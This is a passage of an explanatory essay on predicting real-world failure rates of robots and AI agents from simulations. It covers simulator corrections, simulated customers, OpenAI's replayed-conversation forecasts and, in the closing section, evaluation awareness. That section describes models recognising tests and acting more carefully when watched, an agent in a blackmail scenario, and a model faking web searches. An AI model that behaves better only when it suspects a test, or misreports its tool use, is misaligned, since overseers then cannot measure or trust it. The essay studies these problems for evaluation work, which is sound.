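Khor and Weng trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in one physics simulator and tested them in another. They then measured each controller's average reward on the real robot and compared the simulated and real rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

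In the undisturbed test, 13 controllers made the robot step in place. The researchers also ran an adversarial simulation, in which each controller faced an attacker trained to push its joints and limbs off course. In the disturbed test, five controllers walked the real robot over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. Instead of modelling these objects, the simulator applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet. Khor and Weng scored this test with both the full reward and a stability reward that counted only how upright and steady the torso was.

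| Real test and reward | Controllers | Simulation used | Correlation of simulated and real rankings | Correlation using the worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, full reward | 13 | Undisturbed | Below 0.25 | Up to 0.55, at *k* = 2.5 |
| Undisturbed, full reward | 13 | Adversarial | Below 0.25 | Not applied |
| Disturbed, full reward | 5 | Disturbed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Disturbed, stability reward | 5 | Disturbed | −0.3 | Up to 0.9 |
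| Disturbed, stability reward | 5 | Undisturbed | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The adversarial simulation predicted the real ranking slightly less well than the plain simulation did. This fits the theorem by Weng and colleagues that aggressive tests have no general advantage. The attacker drove the robot into states it rarely reached in real use, so surviving those states did not predict ordinary stepping well. The worst-case estimate, by contrast, reweighted only states that had already occurred in the plain simulation.

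### Chance, the choice of *k* and the proof

The results are encouraging, but the groups of controllers are small. A random ranking of five controllers would have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the real ranking about 4% of the time. With 13 controllers, a random ranking would have a correlation of at least 0.55 about 3% of the time.

Those percentages apply to a value of *k* chosen in advance. Khor and Weng tried a range of values and picked the best by comparing each with the real ranking, so the correlation of 0.55 has the same selection bias as the best of many backtests. If they had tried ten unrelated rankings, the best would have reached 0.55 by chance about a quarter of the time. Neighbouring values of *k* give closely related rankings, so the true figure is lower, but still above 3%. In the estimate's favour, no value of *k* did worse than the plain simulation in the undisturbed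 test, and every value gave a positive correlation in the disturbed stability test.

An engineer with a new robot would not know how the controllers rank on real hardware. Khor and Weng acknowledge that the best *k* is difficult to find and that the effect of *k* on accuracy is often irregular. Finding the best *k* by testing the controllers on hardware would bring back the trial and error the method was meant to replace.

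They also offer a proof that the worst-case estimate is always at least as likely as the plain simulation to rank two controllers correctly, but the two example controllers are a counterexample. If the simulator is exactly right, A is better than B. The plain simulation then ranks them correctly, but the worst-case estimate with *k* = 0.1 puts B first.

The proof has two errors. The first is its claim that rewards vary less under the worst-case weights than in the simulation. For controller A, the weights raise the share of bad states from 10% to 19.5%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.16. The variance also rises whenever failures are rare, as they usually are for a gate. If the refund agent's harm rate triples in the worst case, the variance roughly triples too.

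The proof then uses an upper bound on the error of each estimate:

|real average − estimated average| ≤ *C*√(variance of the reward under the estimate's weights),

where *C* is a constant. From the smaller bound for the worst-case estimate, Khor and Weng infer a smaller error, but this does not follow. If one clock is at most 3 minutes wrong and another at most 5, the second may still be the more accurate. When the simulator is exactly right, its error is zero, and any reweighting that changes the average makes the estimate worse.

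Without the proof, support for the worst-case estimate depends on the results from the 18 controllers. The estimate may have worked because it penalises inconsistency, and steady controllers happen to cope better with the real world. That would help a developer choose a controller for a walking robot, but not predict how often the robot will fall.

A second pessimistic score, from Wu and colleagues' RoboGauge test suite for four-legged robots, has a similar record. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, recommend testing robots under steadily harder tasks and disturbances. RoboGauge does this by raising the difficulty of the terrain until the robot no longer succeeds in all five runs. It averages only the lowest half of the scores for each type of movement.

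RoboGauge scored Wu and colleagues' controller at 0.67 and three earlier controllers at 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51. When the researchers pulled the real robot sideways, the controllers stayed upright in 18, 11, 8 and 7 of 20 trials, in the same order as their scores. On the tiled stairs, the second- and third-ranked controllers swapped places. An ordinary average of the same simulated runs might have ranked the controllers just as well, so the match doesn't show that pessimistic scoring helped.

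### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Engineers who can run even a few real trials have an alternative to guessing how wrong the simulator might be. They can measure its error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run some tasks both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

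*μ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

The first sum covers the *N* tasks run only in simulation, where *f*ⱼ is the simulated result. The second covers the *n* paired tasks, where *Y*ᵢ is the real result and *f*ᵢ the simulated one.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 800 of 1,000 tasks run only in simulation. In ten paired tasks, it succeeds nine times in simulation and seven times in reality. The estimate is

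0.80 + (0.70 − 0.90) = 0.60.

The real trials alone would have given 70%. But the simulated arm did better on those ten tasks than on the other 1,000, so those ten were probably easier than average, and the estimate adjusts for that.

The correction works whether the simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize their controller's performance, which might have made the simulator too optimistic. The paired trials would remove such a bias on average, but a worst-case estimate would have to allow for it in advance without knowing its size.

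SureSim also gives a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of trials, provided that the tasks are random draws from the conditions of interest. The interval is narrower than one from real trials alone only if the differences *Y* − *f* vary less than the real results do. Their variance is

Var(*Y* − *f*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2Cov(*Y*, *f*).

If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between them must therefore exceed 0.5 before the simulator is any help.

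Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on about 120 different objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% interval had an average width of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, versus 0.187 from real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow without the simulator.

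A second controller, tested from four starting positions, had a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. The simulator reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. The intervals stayed wide no matter how many simulations the researchers added, which protects a developer from overconfidence in a bad simulator.

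The experiment did not fully meet the condition about random draws. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Badithela and colleagues filtered the extra objects to resemble the real ones, but if the extra objects were easier to pick up, the estimate would still be too high.

*Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* uses paired trials in a similar way for self-driving cars and four-legged robots. It adjusts the real average according to how closely the paired results correlate, which also reduces the number of real trials needed. But in simulated checks, Badithela and colleagues found that the method's intervals could miss the true average more often than their stated confidence allows. Engineers who only want to know which controller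 is better can save trials without a simulator. The method in *Beyond Binary Success*, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and needed up to 70% fewer trials than testing with a fixed number.

### Betting on the next real trial

Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, leave the simulator's error uncorrected and use its predictions to decide how much each real trial should count. Before each trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The method places an imaginary bet between 0 and 1 on that prediction:

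bet = min(1, *φ*|*m* − *θ*|/*v*).

Here *θ* is the current estimate, *m* and *v* are the mean and variance that the simulators predict, and *φ* is a caution factor of at most 1. The new estimate is the average of the real results, each weighted by its bet. If three trials give errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 with bets of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the weighted average is 0.275 and the plain average is 0.3. Simulators that predict the real results well gain influence over later bets.

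The bets are also a check on the simulators. An imaginary fortune starts at 1 and grows when the bets are right. If the simulators cannot predict the next result, the chance that the fortune reaches 20 by the end of the test is at most 5%. A growing fortune is evidence that the simulators contain useful information, but it does not give the probability that the weighted average beats the plain one.

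Chen and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that moved a bucket to a target, measuring how far from the target it ended up. Their "simulators" were probability distributions unrelated to the arm. Most collections produced more accurate estimates than the plain average, especially towards the end of each 30-trial test. A collection deliberately skewed towards low values did not improve the estimates.

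Chen and colleagues averaged their results over 90 tests, but these provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would. They made the tests by taking every run of 30 consecutive trials from the same 119, and only three such runs fit without overlapping. The practical version of the method is also not guaranteed to beat the plain average, and its estimate comes without the confidence interval that a gate would need.

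### Rare harms need many more paired trials

All these experiments measured frequent outcomes, such as a dropped object or a misplaced bucket. Simulator estimates are much harder to correct for rare harms. If the refund agent's live harm rate is 0.12%, 60 live requests will contain no wrong payment 93% of the time. The paired trials would probably show no error in the simulator, and the corrected estimate would stay near 0.04%. Even if real and simulated results agreed in all 60 cases, the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate would be almost 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 paired requests without a disagreement.

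The shop could reduce the number by concentrating on the requests where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, as Badithela and colleagues suggest for future work. In the simulation, the agent made 4 wrong payments on the 200 awkward claims, which make up 2% of all requests. Suppose the shop also gives the agent 200 real claims of this kind, with a clerk checking each payment before it goes out, and the agent tries to make 12 wrong payments. The simulated error rate on awkward claims was then 4 percentage points too low. Since these claims are 2% of requests, correcting for this adds 0.08 points to the overall error rate, which rises from 0.04% to 0.12% and blocks the agent. The shop would still need separate evidence that the other 98% of requests are as safe as they look.

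## Simulated users and tools, and the direction in which they mislead

The main reason to add pessimism is the belief that simulators make agents look safer than they are. Robot simulators can err in either direction. With AI agents, the main concern is the simulated customer, which is played by an LLM. Developers train LLMs to be helpful, and a helpful customer is easy to serve. In 2026, several research teams replaced the simulated customer with people to see whether the results changed. OpenAI instead replayed real conversations with a new model and compared the results with the model's behaviour after release.

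### People in place of simulated customers

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). Each person read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each worked through all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The team also had 31 LLMs play the customer with the same agent on the same tasks.

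The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose LLMs that simulated users, and its highest success rate with them was 77.8%. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people, about 1.6 times the lowest simulated rate of 22.2%. The usual error was smaller, since 77.8% is the most extreme of 31 results.

Zhou and colleagues found four differences between the simulated customers and the people.

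| Behaviour | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style | GPT-4o was polite in 49% of messages, and 1% of its messages had three words or fewer | 15% polite, 29% with three words or fewer |
| Information given | UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 per message |
| Doubt | GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of messages, UserLM-8B in 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Reaction to trouble | GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of messages | 8.4%, with more accusing language |

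In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later had trouble identifying the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and asked for the refund through PayPal. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

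Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The term suits the simulated customers' politeness and early sharing of information better than their doubt, because hedging twice as often as real people could make the agent's work harder.

Simulated users may also give away what they are supposed to withhold. *ARGUS* (2026) examines how well simulated users follow their instructions. With ordinary simulators, 48% to 61% of agents' successes came from conversations in which the simulated user broke a rule, for example by revealing key information early or accepting any compromise when the agent struggled. The agents might have succeeded in some of those conversations anyway, so these figures are upper limits on the share of successes that the rule-breaking explains.

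For a deployment gate, how well a simulator predicts an agent's success rate matters more than how closely it resembles people. A simulator can predict that rate without sounding human. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and calculated the average gap between simulated and human success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 8.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point gap between groups of people, but it scored only 62 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, who scored 93. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest resemblance score of any LLM, at 76, but a larger gap of 11.9 points. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also reports that the most lifelike simulators were not consistently the best at predicting outcomes.

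### A second study with mixed results

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each τ-bench retail task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five.

The simulator overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. With American participants, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed every simulated run.

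Chance explains part of the second result. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. The same selection effect, in the opposite direction, makes the best of many backtests look too good.

The error also depended on who the customers were. By design, the 18 tasks had an average simulated success rate of 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated rate was about right on average for the first group and about 11 percentage points too high for the second. A shop that validated its simulator only on the first group could release an agent that served the second badly.

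The agents' success rates with people may be too low in these studies because the participants were acting. Someone playing a customer can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong product, which a real customer with a broken air purifier is unlikely to do. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user alone for 62% and 40% of the failures, respectively. Some of the users' mistakes, such as misunderstanding the agent's question, would also happen in live use, but others came from the experiment.

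The participants in the Carnegie Mellon study may also have been easier to serve than real customers. Zhou and colleagues used an LLM to screen out people who had played their part carelessly, but some real customers are careless. All the participants lived in the United States and talked to only one agent.

The scoring adds further uncertainty, because the participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed as successes, and 33% of those it passed as failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues used the same check for people and LLMs, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either success rate.

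Neither study measured harm directly. The closest measure is how often the agent took an action beyond the correct ones, which would include an unwarranted refund. Seshadri and colleagues found such actions in 5.6% of simulated conversations and in 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the simulated rate. If the same factors applied to the refund agent's simulated harm rate of 0.04%, its live rate would be between 0.05% and 0.095%. The upper figure is just under the shop's limit of 0.1%.

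### Making simulated customers less agreeable

Telling the LLM to act as a more difficult customer does not necessarily make the test more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average error in predicted success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was only one prompt, and a better one might work.

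*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) had better evidence of how real customers behave, because its customers were deciding whether to spend their own money. It used 2,790 conversations between an LLM sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had another LLM classify the real and simulated messages.

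The simulator reproduced the eventual buyers almost exactly. Among people who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. These customers seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. The simulator did not produce false sales, but it showed continued interest from people who in reality said they were busy and stopped replying.

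Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The average error fell to about a fifth of what it had been, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The simulator was now too reluctant when playing buyers and still too keen when playing non-buyers. A pessimistic adjustment can therefore correct an average while making the wrong customers more difficult. In the refund shop's simulation, honest customers could argue more while fraudsters still give up as soon as the agent asks for proof.

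Another option is to train the simulator on messages from real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at Berkeley with 283 people. They trained small LLM assistants by having them talk to different simulators. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing LLM to the untrained original 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with a simulator based on real messages 58% of the time. Using a larger role-playing LLM did not help. However, the experiment tested how useful the simulators were for training chatbots, and a simulator that is good for training may still predict failure rates poorly.

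Researchers differ on what it means when such specialised simulators lower an agent's score. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) takes the lower scores as a sign that more cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent also succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people, but the team attributed this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A test that is harsh because the simulated customer is confused may block a good agent without revealing how it would treat real customers.

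### Graders that measure satisfaction

A simulator can also make an agent look too good by counting failures as successes. *GAUGE*, by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei of Amazon (2026), examines a common kind of gate in which simulated customers talk to each candidate agent, an LLM scores the conversations, and the developer releases the agent with the higher score. The paper compares these scores with whether the agents completed their tasks.

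Three people also rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcome. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate of the whole sample, so a satisfying rating was no evidence of success. An LLM grader that saw the tool calls and checked whether the agent had resolved the request did better. On a larger set with a failure rate of 40.2%, only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed.

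The better grader ranked 25 agents almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking and the true one. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Developers often choose between versions this similar. Even a perfect ranking would not establish whether the better version was safe enough, as the robot experiments also showed.

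### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method avoids unrealistic simulated customers by using what real users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent user messages to an existing model. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
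2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the live replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, invented facts and lying about tool results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after its release, but finalised them before looking at the live results.

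This is a representative simulation, and its realistic conversations make it harder for a model to recognise a test. The simulation covers only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how users would react to the new model over a longer conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The refund shop could do something similar with its clerks' old chats. The agent would write the next reply, and a mock payment system would record any refund. Customers might write differently to an agent than they did to a clerk, but the shop could use real fraud attempts instead of inventing them.

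### Forecasts compared with hard prompts

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They had such prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content, which across three model changes gave 27 cases where each method could predict whether live misbehaviour would rise or fall.

| Cases | Correct directions from replayed conversations | Correct directions from hard prompts |
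|---|---|---|
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Live rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremist content | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 only, live rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Replaying conversations was better in every row, but three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes involved extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the hard prompts, so they could not predict a change in it. Extremist content was also very rare in live use, at no more than 5 cases per 100,000 replies. Without it, the two methods differ by two cases out of ten.

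The team also used the hard prompts to forecast live rates. For each kind of content, they fitted the line

log(live rate) = *α* log(failure rate on hard prompts) + *β*

to the results of three earlier models. With three points for two unknowns, the line could easily be wrong, so some of the error may come from the conversion rather than the prompts. The replayed conversations gave a better forecast for six of the nine kinds of content. The average advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), but the team had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

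A much simpler forecast was harder to beat, namely that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts by

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* of the *N* live replies showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. The replayed conversations won in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but their average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence of an overall gain (*p* = 0.66).

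This result depends heavily on a few categories. Without calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, the two average scores would be almost equal. An earlier analysis looked better for the replayed conversations (*p* = 0.20), partly because the team entered the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected the mistake and reported both versions.

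The replayed conversations gave the closer forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows which rates will change that much until after the release.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and forecasts can achieve a high correlation just by separating common misbehaviours from rare ones.

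### Forecasts that were too low

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Replaying conversations gave a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a large improvement, but the problem had become about three times as common. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have wrongly passed GPT-5.4.

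Most of the other errors for GPT-5.4 were also optimistic. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 was correct to the nearest tenth. All nine forecasts that were wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 were too low. For example, invented facts were forecast at 127 and observed at 322, and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally was forecast at 10.6 and observed at 32.1. The categories share a simulator and graders, so a single fault could have lowered many of the forecasts.

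The forecasts for earlier models erred less consistently. Of the nine kinds of disallowed content, the forecasts were too low for seven with GPT-5.1 and five with GPT-5.2. Several GPT-5.2 forecasts were far too high, including one of 27.6 cases of hateful content per 100,000, compared with 17.8 in live use. OpenAI has some evidence that its forecasts are optimistic, which it could use to set a safety factor, but the size and direction of the errors varied between models.

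### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have started asking for different things or because the simulator does not work like the live product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

live rate / forecast = (live rate / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / forecast).

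Only the simulator differs from live use in the first ratio, and only the source of the conversations differs in the second. The two errors can offset each other. If the simulator halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulator alone must therefore have lowered the rate by a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, and has since fixed this.

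This affects how a developer should respond to a low forecast. Neither more old conversations nor a harsher mix of users would have corrected the calculator hacking error. Running the current model in the simulator and comparing the results with its live record can expose such a fault before the next model is ready.

The age of the conversations also caused errors, though smaller ones, and using the most recent conversations might reduce them. Outside researchers usually have no access to live records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. In a separate post on the public data, OpenAI says the forecasts were worst where use has changed most, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

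### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues therefore had an LLM write the tools' replies and gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat a real reply when the agent made the same call;
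- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The test of the tool simulator used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. Another LLM saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the four kinds of extra help, the LLM wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

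GPT-5.4 was both the tool simulator and the judge, so the judge may have missed mistakes that a person or a different model would notice. For a gate, it is more useful to check whether the simulated and real misbehaviour rates match. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, its rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This was an easy case, since a model repeating its own work often makes the same tool calls and the simulator can copy the original results. The simulator has less to copy when a new model makes different calls.

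The original conversation also preserves tool failures, such as a service outage or a failed connection. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected failures like these often lead to misbehaviour. A developer whose mock tools always work will therefore probably underestimate the harm rate, even with perfect simulated users.

### Forecasting common failures and finding severe ones

Hard prompts gave poor forecasts of live error rates, but OpenAI did not design them for that purpose. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* says that OpenAI built its current set around cases that existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average live traffic. For instance, GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of the hard prompts on harassment, but in only 0.06% of live replies. A developer who applied a limit meant for live traffic to the hard-prompt results would block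 almost any model.

A perfect score on hard prompts can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 gave disallowed answers to hard prompts about non-violent crime 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did, yet the live rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The perfect score therefore did not indicate how often users would meet the problem. It also does not show that GPT-5.4 was safer with hard prompts than with ordinary ones, because even 1,000 prompts without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, about 26 times the live rate.

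Hard prompts can still help find severe failures, because a random sample can easily miss rare ones. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and calls it "a complement to, not a replacement for" red-teaming and other adversarial tests. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskiest conversations, then reweighting the results to match the normal mix of conversations. This would help with rare failures, but not with failures that no past conversation could trigger.

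With enough replayed conversations, the refund shop can readily measure an error rate as low as its limit of 1 wrong payment per 1,000 tasks. But suppose a certain series of messages, which no customer has ever sent, would make the agent refund every order on a customer's account. Replaying old conversations would not reveal this fault, but a red-teamer might find it in an afternoon. The shop would then have good reason to block the agent until the fault was fixed, because one such attack could cost more than a year of ordinary wrong payments.

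## Agents that recognise a test

The argument for harsh tests assumes that an agent behaves the same way in the test as in live use. Robots and trading rules cannot break that assumption on purpose. A trading rule turns prices into orders, and a walking robot's controller turns joint angles and speeds into motor commands. Either may do worse outside the simulator because its inputs differ, but neither contains any information about tests that could affect its behaviour.

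An LLM's training text includes exam papers, benchmark questions and articles about how researchers test AI models. An LLM also receives the whole situation as text, so it can work out that a customer is invented and choose its next message accordingly. This ability is called test recognition here and evaluation awareness in most of the literature.

Contrived, high-stakes scenarios may be easier for agents to recognise as tests, because they combine events that rarely happen together. In one well-known scenario, an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it within minutes, that the same executive is having an affair, and that the chief executive is unreachable on a flight. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a version of it in 2026, Gemini described this combination in its reasoning during one run as "a classic puzzle setup". Anthropic withheld Claude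 Haiku 4.5's full results on three families of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often stated that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real emergencies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How a harsher test can give a lower harm rate

Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share *p* of simulated tasks. Its harm rate is *g* when it suspects one and *h* when it does not. The simulated harm rate is then

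*s* = (1 − *p*)*h* + *pg*.

Harsher scenarios are meant to raise *h*. If they also raise *p*, and the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured rate can fall.

| Refund agent's test | Tasks in which it suspects a test | Harm rate without suspicion | Harm rate with suspicion | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 10% | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Harsher | 80% | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.064% |

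The shop's limit is 0.1%, so the representative test blocks this agent and the harsher one releases it. If the agent never suspects a test in live use, its harm rate there is 0.12%, and the release is a false pass. The harsher test would have blocked the agent if it had suspected a test in fewer than about 64% of tasks. If an agent instead takes more risks when it suspects a test, the harsher test may cause a false block.

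Harsher scenarios can make an agent suspect a test, but a stricter pass mark, a confidence bound or a haircut cannot, because the agent does not see them. These three still give little protection against an agent that already recognises the test, because it will meet any pass mark if it makes no wrong payments whenever it suspects a test.

### Three measures of recognition

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was an early study of whether models can recognise a test. According to a June 2026 review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the study asked models which of 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets came from tests. The score is the chance of rating a random test prompt as more test-like than a random live one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. People and models did better with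 agents' work than with chats, because folder names and system settings give extra clues.

Williams and colleagues took three measures on GPT-5.2. They compared its live conversations with conventional tests, including alignment tests, coding benchmarks and mathematics problems.

| Measure | Method | Conventional tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the transcript and labels it as a test or live use | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
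| Stated suspicion | A monitor searches the model's reasoning for statements that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in ability tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | A monitor searches for reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of those conversations as tests. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, and a new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect the change in style.

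Detection measures whether a model can recognise a test when it is asked directly and given a finished transcript. An agent with that ability may still never consider, in the middle of a refund, whether the customer is real. Stated suspicion shows that the model did consider it, but this measure misses any suspicion the model didn't write down.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story, which covers more than suspecting a test. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it believes the user is real. Metagaming does not reliably make a model behave better. In one task, OpenAI's o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but it took misaligned actions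 about as often at the end as at the start.

A model may also detect that it is being tested without writing anything about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the activations of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the real-user prompt and averaged the differences over the pairs to get a direction *v*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the score *a*·*v* measures how far the activations lean towards "real user".

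At each model's best layer, this score separated real chats from benchmark questions with an accuracy above 0.7, on the same scale as Needham's. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognition, and the score barely predicted which answers did. The score may partly measure style, which also differs between real chats and benchmark questions. A developer who only searches an agent's reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" could miss most of the recognition.

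### What models do when they suspect a test

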